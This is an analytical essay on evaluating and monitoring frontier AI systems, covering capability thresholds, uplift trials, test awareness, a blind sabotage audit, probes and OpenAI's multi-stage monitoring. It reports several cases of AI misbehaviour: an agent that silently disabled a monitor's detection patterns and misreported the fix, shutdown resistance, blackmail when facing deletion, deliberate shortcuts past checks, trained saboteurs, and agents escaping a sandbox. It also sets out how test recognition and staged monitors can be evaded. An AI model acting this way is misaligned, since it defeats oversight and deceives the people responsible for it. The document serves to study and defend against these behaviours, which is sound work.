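METR called none of the three numbers robust, but it still judged that Sol's skills in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. These are sensible reasons to expect an ordinary new model, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump in capabilities, which is what a safety test most needs to detect.

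METR had stronger evidence in late 2025, when it called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models. The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and the upper bound of the interval was under six hours, which could support that judgement.

OpenAI also had to approve the text about Sol before METR published it. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. However, it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

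### When the tasks are unlike the work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace skilled workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. METR acknowledges much of the criticism of its tasks. They involve no interaction with other agents, and the AI systems did worse on messier work.

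In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with records of AI use by AI companies' own staff. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

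Part of this gap arises because task length is measured differently. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR times, so the same job counts as a much shorter task inside a company. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam's figures are good evidence against assuming that an agent with a long time horizon can take over a researcher's job, but much weaker evidence that a system is harmless, since staff doing their daily work aren't trying to find the most it can do.

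METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks address the missing upper bound, and the judgement tasks address part of Witkin's objection. However, people have to score some of the judgement tasks, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

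### A trial that found no difference

In some fields, the danger is what people could do with a system's help, so researchers test people who have that help. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core work, compared with 6.6% of the others.

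The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but only 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without it, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

The researchers also pooled the results of the separate laboratory tasks, which gave them more data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, and the high end that it made them more than two and a half times as likely to. That range is wide enough that people who believed before the trial that the models were harmless, or that they were dangerous, could still believe it afterward.

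The trial's results are still useful because they are hard to reconcile with a tenfold improvement on these tasks. But to show that a model is acceptably safe, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable increase in advance, say 1.5 times, and run a trial big enough for the whole interval to fall below it. Even then, the result would apply only to the models tested and to people with training similar to the participants'.

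### Acting on a danger nobody can rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, though it had not established that it was. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

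OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", its top risk level, for cyberattack skills. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyberattack skills.

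Despite the uncertainty, both companies released their models but limited what most users could do with the dangerous skills. This kept much of the benefit of release, so the precaution sacrifices much less than withholding the models would, provided that the safeguards work.

The "cannot rule out" rule follows from the difference between what success and failure in a test can show. If developers restricted a model only after proving it dangerous, weak elicitation would count in favor of release, and developers would have little reason to improve it. Under the rule, a developer who wants fewer restrictions has to produce a test that would have found the danger if it existed. Like the strong precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer.

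Critics object that this makes the threshold depend on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. Two equally capable models can end up in different classes because one developer had harder tasks. Once a model solves every task in a set, developers can't use those tasks to rule out a danger in that model or its successors, so every later model gets the strict treatment whether it needs it or not. A developer can also be too lenient by deciding that a few weak tests are enough to rule out a danger.

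A dispute over Anthropic's research shows how much can depend on measurement. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold the company set for itself, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached that point.

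In September METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that looked for signs of such a speed-up. METR had 10 business days of access, ran five tasks, and said the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had met any particular threshold. In a separate, much deeper investigation, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November they estimated that progress on easily measured tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

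thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra as saying that the threshold looks "already" crossed. The estimate doesn't settle it, because the range extends well to either side of two. On a simple reading, if AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it alone makes research about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the line. Some of the change since August may be real progress, but the deeper access also gave METR evidence that five tasks could not have supplied.

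Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary and potentially useful to competitors. A regulator with only the public version couldn't repeat the analysis and would have to either accept METR's judgement about the speed-up or set it aside.

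## What behaviour shows about a system's intentions

An AI coding agent received an urgent request to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory and crashing. The service searched the output of other AI models for signs of trouble, such as deception or attempts to avoid shutdown. The agent rewrote the functions that load the search patterns so that they returned empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed.

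This transcript of a simulated task comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The edit might well stop the crashes, but the service would no longer detect the behaviour it was meant to find. A team that saw only the edit could explain it in four ways. The agent may not have realised that the patterns mattered. It may have misread the instruction and thought that stopping the crashes was the whole job. It may have learned in training to do whatever passes the visible check, a habit known as test-gaming or reward hacking. Or it may have a stable aim that nobody authorised, such as weakening oversight of AI.

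In this case the researchers, who work at Anthropic, knew the model's intentions because they had trained it to sabotage the company. Developers usually don't know a system's intentions, but the right response depends on them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused agent, but an agent that is deliberately undermining oversight would look for a way around the filter. The essay lists ten alarming acts for which investigators found more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after it came across planted, defamatory material about Anthropic, which it took for a kind of attack that its training had taught it to ignore. These cases were chosen to support the essay's point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

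### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different if the team changes the situation and runs the agent again.

| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ask a fresh copy whether the edited service still works | It often answers yes |
| Misread instruction | State that detection must keep working | The behaviour stops |
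| Learned test-gaming | Change the check that the work must pass | The shortcut changes with the check, in any kind of software |
| Unauthorised aim | Compare monitoring software with unrelated software | The damage is concentrated in the monitoring software and survives clearer instructions |

No single result is conclusive. An agent that aims to weaken oversight might also stop once the instruction is explicit, because a second violation would be harder to excuse.

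Researchers have used this method to examine reports that AI models resist shutdown. Palisade Research found that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through the problems, they told the model in a message that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately.

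In the original version, the model complied 7% of the time. In many of the other runs, it tried only to submit or save its answers first, not to sabotage the shutdown. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions included a shutdown warning and an order to comply, and to 100% when they also put compliance ahead of the maths. It stayed at 100% with the added information that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The model also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished the problems.

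Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that conflicting instructions explain the resistance to shutdown better than a drive to survive does. They don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, and some resistance remained when Palisade used its own clearer instructions.

A critic commenting on their post objected that the model may have reasoned that staying on would help it finish, even if it then gave more weight to the explicit order. One of the investigators replied that people can restrain a goal they set for a single session by adding instructions, but that this would be much harder with a goal the system carries from one session to the next. The critic answered that staying on is useful for almost any goal, so the same behaviour would keep returning even without a lasting goal. If an intention is a stable disposition, a tendency that returns with every new task counts as one. But the experiment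 can't show whether Gemini has such a tendency, because its behaviour depended so heavily on the wording.

An ambiguous instruction doesn't excuse a system that understands the ambiguity and uses it. In the 2025 paper *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that it understood an instruction was ambiguous by listing both possible readings, and then chose the more advantageous one.

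Another method is to change only the system's own stake in a decision. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model advises whether to replace an AI system with a newer one, once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of the replacement. If it recommends keeping the existing system in the first role and replacing it in the second, its advice depends on its role rather than the facts. The bias was strongest when the newer system was less than 2% better. This method doesn't rely on the model's claims about its motives, but a model that is merely playing its assigned role could produce the same reversal.

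The essay on warning shots also describes an investigation that combined several such tests. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software, but older errors in the code blocked its work. In 13% of runs, it disobeyed its instructions and bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when the investigators reduced the number of errors. When they asked it what someone else should do, it never advised leaving the errors in place. The model therefore seemed to be avoiding work on purpose. The investigators then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to hide the relevant part when it had taken the shortcut than when it had not.

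*Model Incrimination* (2026), the paper behind this case, concludes that the model has a real tendency towards less effort. Its evidence that the model didn't think it was defying the user is weaker, because the model could have recognised the test or failed to understand that it had a chance to hide anything. A developer would have good reason to check the model's work, but little reason to treat the model as an adversary.

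### Whether to speak of intentions at all

Some researchers think that words such as "deception" and "self-preservation" imply more than the evidence supports. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before anyone bases decisions about release or regulation on them. They cite a comparison with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which researchers read human abilities into anecdotes about animals.

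In their own experiments, they rescored one set of AI responses with different AI judges and cut-off points, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent responses then counted as misaligned. A reported rate of several per cent may therefore reflect the scoring method, or an effect that any unusual training would have.

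A review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, covers two studies of self-preservation and rates the evidence "weakly plausible". In one study, a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep its goal, so the model may simply have been solving the immediate problem. But neither study tested for subtler behaviour, such as hiding a capability, so both could have missed it.

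People who defend talking about a model's motives usually mean something modest by "motive". The essay on warning shots defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. The essay accepts that a model may not be consistent in the way a person is, and that one part of its computation could cause an act while another part represents disapproval of it.

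On this view, people may speak of a motive when it predicts behaviour correctly. "Laziness" correctly predicted that Kimi would take fewer shortcuts when there was less work to avoid. A strong "drive to survive" predicted that Gemini would resist being wiped, but it complied in all 1,000 runs. Gupta and colleagues don't reject human terms and could accept this standard, so the two sides mostly disagree about how often researchers have met it.

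A decision maker needs less evidence than a scientist who wants to establish that a motive exists. At the 1% threshold in the release example, evidence of a dangerous aim could justify holding the system back even if the evidence is far too weak to publish as a finding.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the staff in the release example, who start from a 5% risk that their agent is unsafe, test its behaviour. A safe agent passes 95% of the time, and an unsafe one 10%. Out of 1,000 such agents, 50 would be unsafe. Five of those would pass, along with about 902 of the 950 safe ones. The risk after a pass is therefore 5 in about 907, or 0.55%, which is low enough to release the agent.

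But an unsafe agent may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. If unsafe agents pass 90% of the time, 45 of the 50 pass, and the risk is still 4.7%. The staff would see the same result, but in this case they should hold the agent back.

The likelihood ratio shows what changed. It is the probability of an observation if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Anyone who knows it can update a risk in one step by using odds, the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe":

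odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

| | Unsafe agent doesn't recognise the test | Unsafe agent recognises the test |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.11 | 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Risk after a pass | 0.55% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 | 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 |
| Risk after a failure | 49% | 9.5% |

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence either way. A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe system would have been less likely to pass. We can't infer how likely an unsafe system is to pass from the fact that safe systems nearly always do.

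For a pass to lower the staff's estimate that the agent is unsafe from 5% to below 1%, an unsafe agent's chance of passing must be less than 0.19 times a safe agent's, which means no more than about 18%. If an unsafe agent has just over a 10% chance of recognising the test and exploiting it, a pass no longer justifies release.

Repeating a weak test is a poor way to reduce the risk. At a ratio of 0.95, the agent would need 31 passes in a row to bring the risk under 1%, and a safe agent would achieve that only about 20% of the time. These figures also assume that the results are independent, but an agent that recognises the first test will probably recognise the next 30 as well.

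### Keeping the system uncertain

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines what tests can achieve against an AI agent that behaves strategically. A principal must decide whether to deploy an agent that may be misaligned. She can't punish it or limit what it does once deployed, but she can first give it simulated versions of the task. Each time, the agent takes either a good action or a bad one. If she never deploys it, both get 0. If she does, she gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one.

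A misaligned agent that knows which tasks are tests behaves well in all of them and badly afterwards. An aligned agent gets the same test results, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the principal learns nothing about whether the agent is aligned, however many tests the principal runs.

Now suppose that the agent can't tell a test from the real task and remembers none of its earlier actions. A developer could arrange this by running many copies of a system from the same saved state. The misaligned agent then has to use the same probability of behaving well, γ, every time. If the principal deploys only after good results in all N tests, the agent's expected payoff is

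γᴺ × (R − (R + 1) × γ)

The first factor is its chance of being deployed, and the second is what it can expect to gain from deployment. An agent that always behaved badly would never be deployed, and one that always behaved well would lose by deployment. The best choice lies in between, at

γ = N / (N + 1) × R / (R + 1)

If R is 1, a misaligned agent passes a single test 25% of the time. With two tests, it behaves well on each one a third of the time and passes both 11% of the time. With ten tests, it passes all of them about 0.04% of the time. An aligned agent always passes, so if the initial risk of misalignment is 5%, passing two tests lowers it to 0.58%. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect.

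Because the agent doesn't know when it has been deployed, it sometimes behaves well in the real task too. It never does so with probability above R / (R + 1), because it would then lose more from deployment than it gained.

When R is greater than 1/G, discipline can be worth more to the principal than screening. If G is 1 and R is 4, a misaligned agent is willing to behave well up to 80% of the time, which would earn the principal 0.6 on average. She can set the pass mark just under 80%, run many tests and deploy both kinds of agent at a profit. In the release example, the harm is 99 times the benefit, so R would have to be more than 99, and a developer in that position should use the tests to screen.

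Screening works even if the principal can't commit to a rule in advance, but the strongest form of discipline requires that commitment. Without it, a principal who expected to profit from a misaligned agent would deploy it regardless of the test results, so the agent would have no reason to behave well.

If the agent remembers its tests, the principal can still keep it uncertain about whether a task is real by choosing the number of tests at random, provided that she commits to running the number drawn. Without that commitment, the tests become useless again. After the largest possible number of tests, the agent knows that the next task is real, and a misaligned agent will misbehave. The principal can foresee this, and the agent's good record makes her no more confident than she was at the start.

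The agent may also pick up clues about whether it is in a test or in real use. With enough tests, screening still works if every clue the agent could see in real use also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. Some tests can be obvious fakes as long as others look just like real work. But if a clue appears only in real use, the agent can wait for it, and screening is no longer guaranteed to work.

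The model also requires tasks that people can simulate and grade. Proving a theorem is easier to simulate and grade than running a long business project. Chen and colleagues add that an agent may have less reason to behave well if it expects a similar successor to take its place. A real system may also not calculate at all, and may just behave better in settings that resemble its training tests. The formulas would not describe such a system, although realistic tests would still help.

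### How often systems recognise tests

Tests of intentions are newer than tests of capabilities, and *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls them "nascent". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's measurements of how well two versions of Claude recognise such tests. When testers asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified test settings 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. The rate at which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions.

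The model's unprompted remarks suggested that awareness had dropped by about four fifths, while its answers to direct questions suggested that it had more than tripled. Neither measure is ideal, and a direct question can prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the task.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. The evidence on whether models act on test awareness is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. Donnelly and colleagues cite other work in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on models'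 answers.

One reason for the difference may be that models recognise different things. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, distinguish a model that has worked out what a test is looking for from one that merely notices an artificial setting. The second can't easily game the test because it doesn't know what the test is for. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model disclosed the surveillance about as often in runs where it remarked that this might be a simulation as in runs where it didn't.

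The 45.5% figure therefore can't be used directly in the release example, where the calculation depends on the chance that an unsafe agent recognises the test and passes because of it. That chance must stay below about 10%. Small effects in ordinary models are only weak evidence that it does, because a system with something to hide has more to gain from acting on that recognition.

Recognising a test can also make a safe system look dangerous. The essay on warning shots describes Gemini models that worked out which kind of misbehaviour a scenario was testing for and then chose it. If safe agents did the same and failed 40% of the time instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio of a failure would drop from 18 to 2.25.

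### A blind audit

The agent that disabled the monitoring service was one of five models in an experiment on Anthropic's own audits. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal work. To make three of them saboteurs, Treutlein and colleagues told a model to sabotage Anthropic and recorded its responses. They removed the instructions and the model's private planning from the record and trained new copies on what was left. The other two models had no training in sabotage.

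An AI agent acting as an auditor tested the models in about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary report for each model. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues report that he classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and gave each of the other models less than a 50% chance of being one.

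Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one that the researchers had trained on the most blatant sabotage. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the other two models' sabotage correctly, but it left these incidents out of its summary reports. The average scores hid them too, because all five models misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, and a few serious incidents made little difference to an average. For example, if 2,000 transcripts score 2 out of 10 on average, replacing 10 of them with clear cases of sabotage that score 10 raises the average only to 2.04.

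Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An average score of 2.04 is almost as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, but a transcript in which a model plainly plans sabotage is far more likely from an unsafe one. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes two mistakes by automatic detectors that researchers discovered only when they read the transcripts. One detector reported dramatic scheming that had not happened, and another missed a model's response to a harmful situation.

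Three saboteurs are too few to establish how often such an audit succeeds. Catching all three is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a detection rate as low as 37%. The release example requires a rate of at least 82%, and an audit would have to catch 15 out of 15 saboteurs to demonstrate that rate.

The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide from an audit. They sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. But the two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

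A careful saboteur might work only slightly below its ability. Every transcript would then look like an honest mistake, so auditors would have to compare average performance. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated auditor make this comparison effectively. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers auditors harder practice, with 56 models that have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as secret political loyalties, and don't confess to them when asked.

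### Stated reasoning

In another transcript from the audit, an employee demanded that a saboteur release a model without authorisation. The saboteur checked the rules and refused, but it had noted in its private reasoning that this might be a test and that a refusal might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. Anyone who scored only the action would have counted this as a pass.

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators usually start by reading it. A stated plan to cause harm is strong evidence that a system is unsafe, because a safe system would rarely write one. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of safety, because a model can stop mentioning something it still recognises, as the fall in Claude's unprompted remarks about tests shows. CSIS also warns that future models may learn to leave out, shape or hide their reasoning.

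The reasons a model states may not be the ones that matter most. In the funding email case, Kimi K2.5 raised the surveillance in 65% of runs and gave many reasons for doing so. Aditya and Gerson removed the material behind each reason in turn. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. The model also disclosed the surveillance to the company's board 88% of the time but to its landlords 11% of the time, a difference that concern for the victims alone would not explain.

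The essay on warning shots reports a similar result for blackmail. In a scenario where Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, it blackmailed people in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, and in 18% without that instruction. Other researchers found that the sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed people.

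Stated reasoning is therefore most useful as a source of explanations to test, and it would be hard to replace in that role. Even with a perfect detector that answered any yes-or-no question about a model's motives, investigators would still have to think of the right question, and few people would have thought to ask whether Opus 4.5 had mistaken a document for an attack.

### Looking inside the model

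Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity, which could reveal what the model doesn't say. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found traces of test awareness in the internal activity of all six openly available models it examined. But to check whether a tool works on a single conversation, researchers need to know whether the model recognised that conversation as a test.

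Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and not to discuss in its reasoning whether it was being tested. The sign appeared in fewer than 1% of responses when they told the model that it was not being evaluated. When they told it that it was, the sign appeared in more than 90% of responses on several sets of questions.

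They then tried to predict the sign before it appeared, using the model's internal activity. They used three tools: linear probes, which look for a pattern learned from examples; the Jacobian Lens, which translates internal activity into likely words; and Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. They scored each tool by the chance that it ranks a random response with the sign above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The best versions of the three tools had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively, across four sets of prompts.

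Suppose a developer had a detector of bad intentions with an AUROC of 0.72, and set it to give false alarms on 5% of safe systems. If its scores for safe and unsafe systems were normally distributed with equal spread, it would catch only about 21% of unsafe systems. If it raised no alarm, the 5% risk in the release example would fall to 4.2%.

The experiment may understate what the tools can do. The sign appeared mostly on questions that looked like exams, and much less often when a suspicious request gave the test away. A tool that correctly detected recognition of the suspicious requests would therefore have scored badly. In other respects the experiment was easy for the tools, because the cues were conspicuous and the model had learned to signal what it recognised.

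Probes for deception can also raise false alarms if they have learned to detect the typical features of stories about deception. Gupta and colleagues point out that probes can react to villainous characters, high stakes or negative language in honest text.

Since no single method is reliable, *Model Incrimination* looks for agreement between independent ones. Two independent clean results, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.4, have a combined ratio of 0.16, which lowers a 5% risk to 0.8%. Either result alone would lower it only to about 2%. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent. A system that recognises an investigation could behave well and produce innocent reasoning because of it, and then the second result adds very little to the first.

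## Monitoring a system in use

Because tests before release miss some behaviour, developers also monitor systems during training and use. Monitoring prevents harm only if an alert reaches someone who can still stop the system.

### From event to decision

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the scheme as of 18 August. Before the expansion, OpenAI had concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the new scheme covers all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. For Astra, it covers any use with tools.

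Suppose an agent in a test tries to enter a computer system unrelated to its task. Simple automatic detectors called classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any reasoning it wrote down and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

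OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like the "cannot rule out" rule for dangerous capabilities, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so a team that can't decide should end up pausing.

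An hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause, which is how long OpenAI's long-running model took to find a weakness in its sandbox. The company's Control Room can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision, so nearly all the delay comes from investigating and deciding. OpenAI names three teams but doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. The researchers may know best whether odd behaviour has an innocent explanation, but a pause delays their own work.

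OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the monitor on the model released to customers automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then ask the user to review the action before the model continues. When another company's software is running the model, the task stops without this review. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work that seems unrelated to security. Users can often tell when the monitor has stopped legitimate work, but they may also approve an action they shouldn't because they want the task finished, and a malicious user would approve almost anything.

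The August scheme adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. If the share were half, the scheme would add about 10% to OpenAI's total computing.

On 29 October, OpenAI described an expanded version. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company tunes the first layer of classifiers to flag as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. It also sends on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Frontier training runs and internal coding work skip this layer and go straight to an AI reviewer, which checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs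 what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

The reviewer checks training runs and coding work at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If the August targets still apply, 90 minutes could then pass between an action and any pause: 30 until the next check, 30 until the alert and 30 for the decision.

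Actual responses can be faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which a model reached the live internet during training. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the system. This time it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the point where the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the point where they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI would now catch a repeat, but weaker evidence that it would catch new kinds of incident, because the company already knew about this attack when it expanded the system.

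### False alarms and misses

Most monitors give each action a score and raise an alert when the score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. OpenAI made the first monitor for its long-running model deliberately conservative, then tuned it to interrupt people less. The company says this did not weaken the safeguards, which is possible only if the monitor got better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

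The share of alerts that are false also depends on the base rate of harmful actions, meaning how common they are. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises nine true alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is real.

Using the likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. An alert is strong evidence of harm because it is 90 times as probable for a harmful action as for a harmless one (0.90 / 0.01). But the odds of harm start at about 1 to 100,000, so an alert raises them only to about 1 to 1,100. By the threshold formula, pausing at every alert would be worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a harmful action were more than 1,100 times the loss from a needless pause.

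People couldn't check all these alerts anyway. At five minutes each, they would take about 830 hours a day, which is a full day's work for more than 100 people. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for every real one also tend to stop looking closely.

A second stage of review changes this greatly. Suppose the second and third stages also each recognise 90% of the harmful actions they see and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones.

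| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions in a day | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Still flagged after the second | 8.1 | about 100 | 7.5% |
| Still flagged after the third | 7.3 | about 1 | 88% |

After two stages of automatic review, a small team can look at every alert, and pausing at each one is worthwhile if a harmful action is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless pause. A rule that makes pausing the default is therefore much more practical when good automatic review comes first. Because the second stage receives only 1% of the actions, it can use 100 times as much computing on each one as the first stage does without using more in total.

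The extra stages raise the number of misses from one a day to 1.9 and then 2.7. A later stage can dismiss false alarms but can't catch a harmful action that an earlier stage missed, which is a good reason to let the first stage flag too much. If the first stage caught 99% of harmful actions and flagged 5% of harmless ones, the second stage would pass on 8.9 true alerts and about 500 false ones. The company would catch almost one more harmful action a day but have 400 more false alarms to check.

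These figures assume that the stages make unrelated mistakes, but every stage may flag legitimate security research as an attack. If the second stage could clear only 80% of the false alarms, 2,000 would remain. The stages can also miss the same attacks, particularly if they all rely on the model's written reasoning, which may leave out its real aims. According to Fortune (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Checking the model's actions and internal activity as well gives the monitor other evidence if that training fails.

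The random 5% sample helps the company estimate how many harmful actions the first stage misses, which it can't learn by counting alerts. In the example, the first stage leaves about 990,000 actions a day unflagged, so the sample would contain about 49,500 of them, five times as many as the stage flags. The stage misses one harmful action a day, and the sample would include one of these about every 20 days, so it is a poor way to catch them.

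OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents produced far fewer alerts than the first stage of the example. By March 2026, it had examined tens of millions of sessions over five months. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read. But a monitor that misses most harmful actions would also produce few alerts.

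### What a clean record proves

People often point to a long run without failures as evidence that a system is safe. Suppose the system fails in a fraction r of trials. The probability of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

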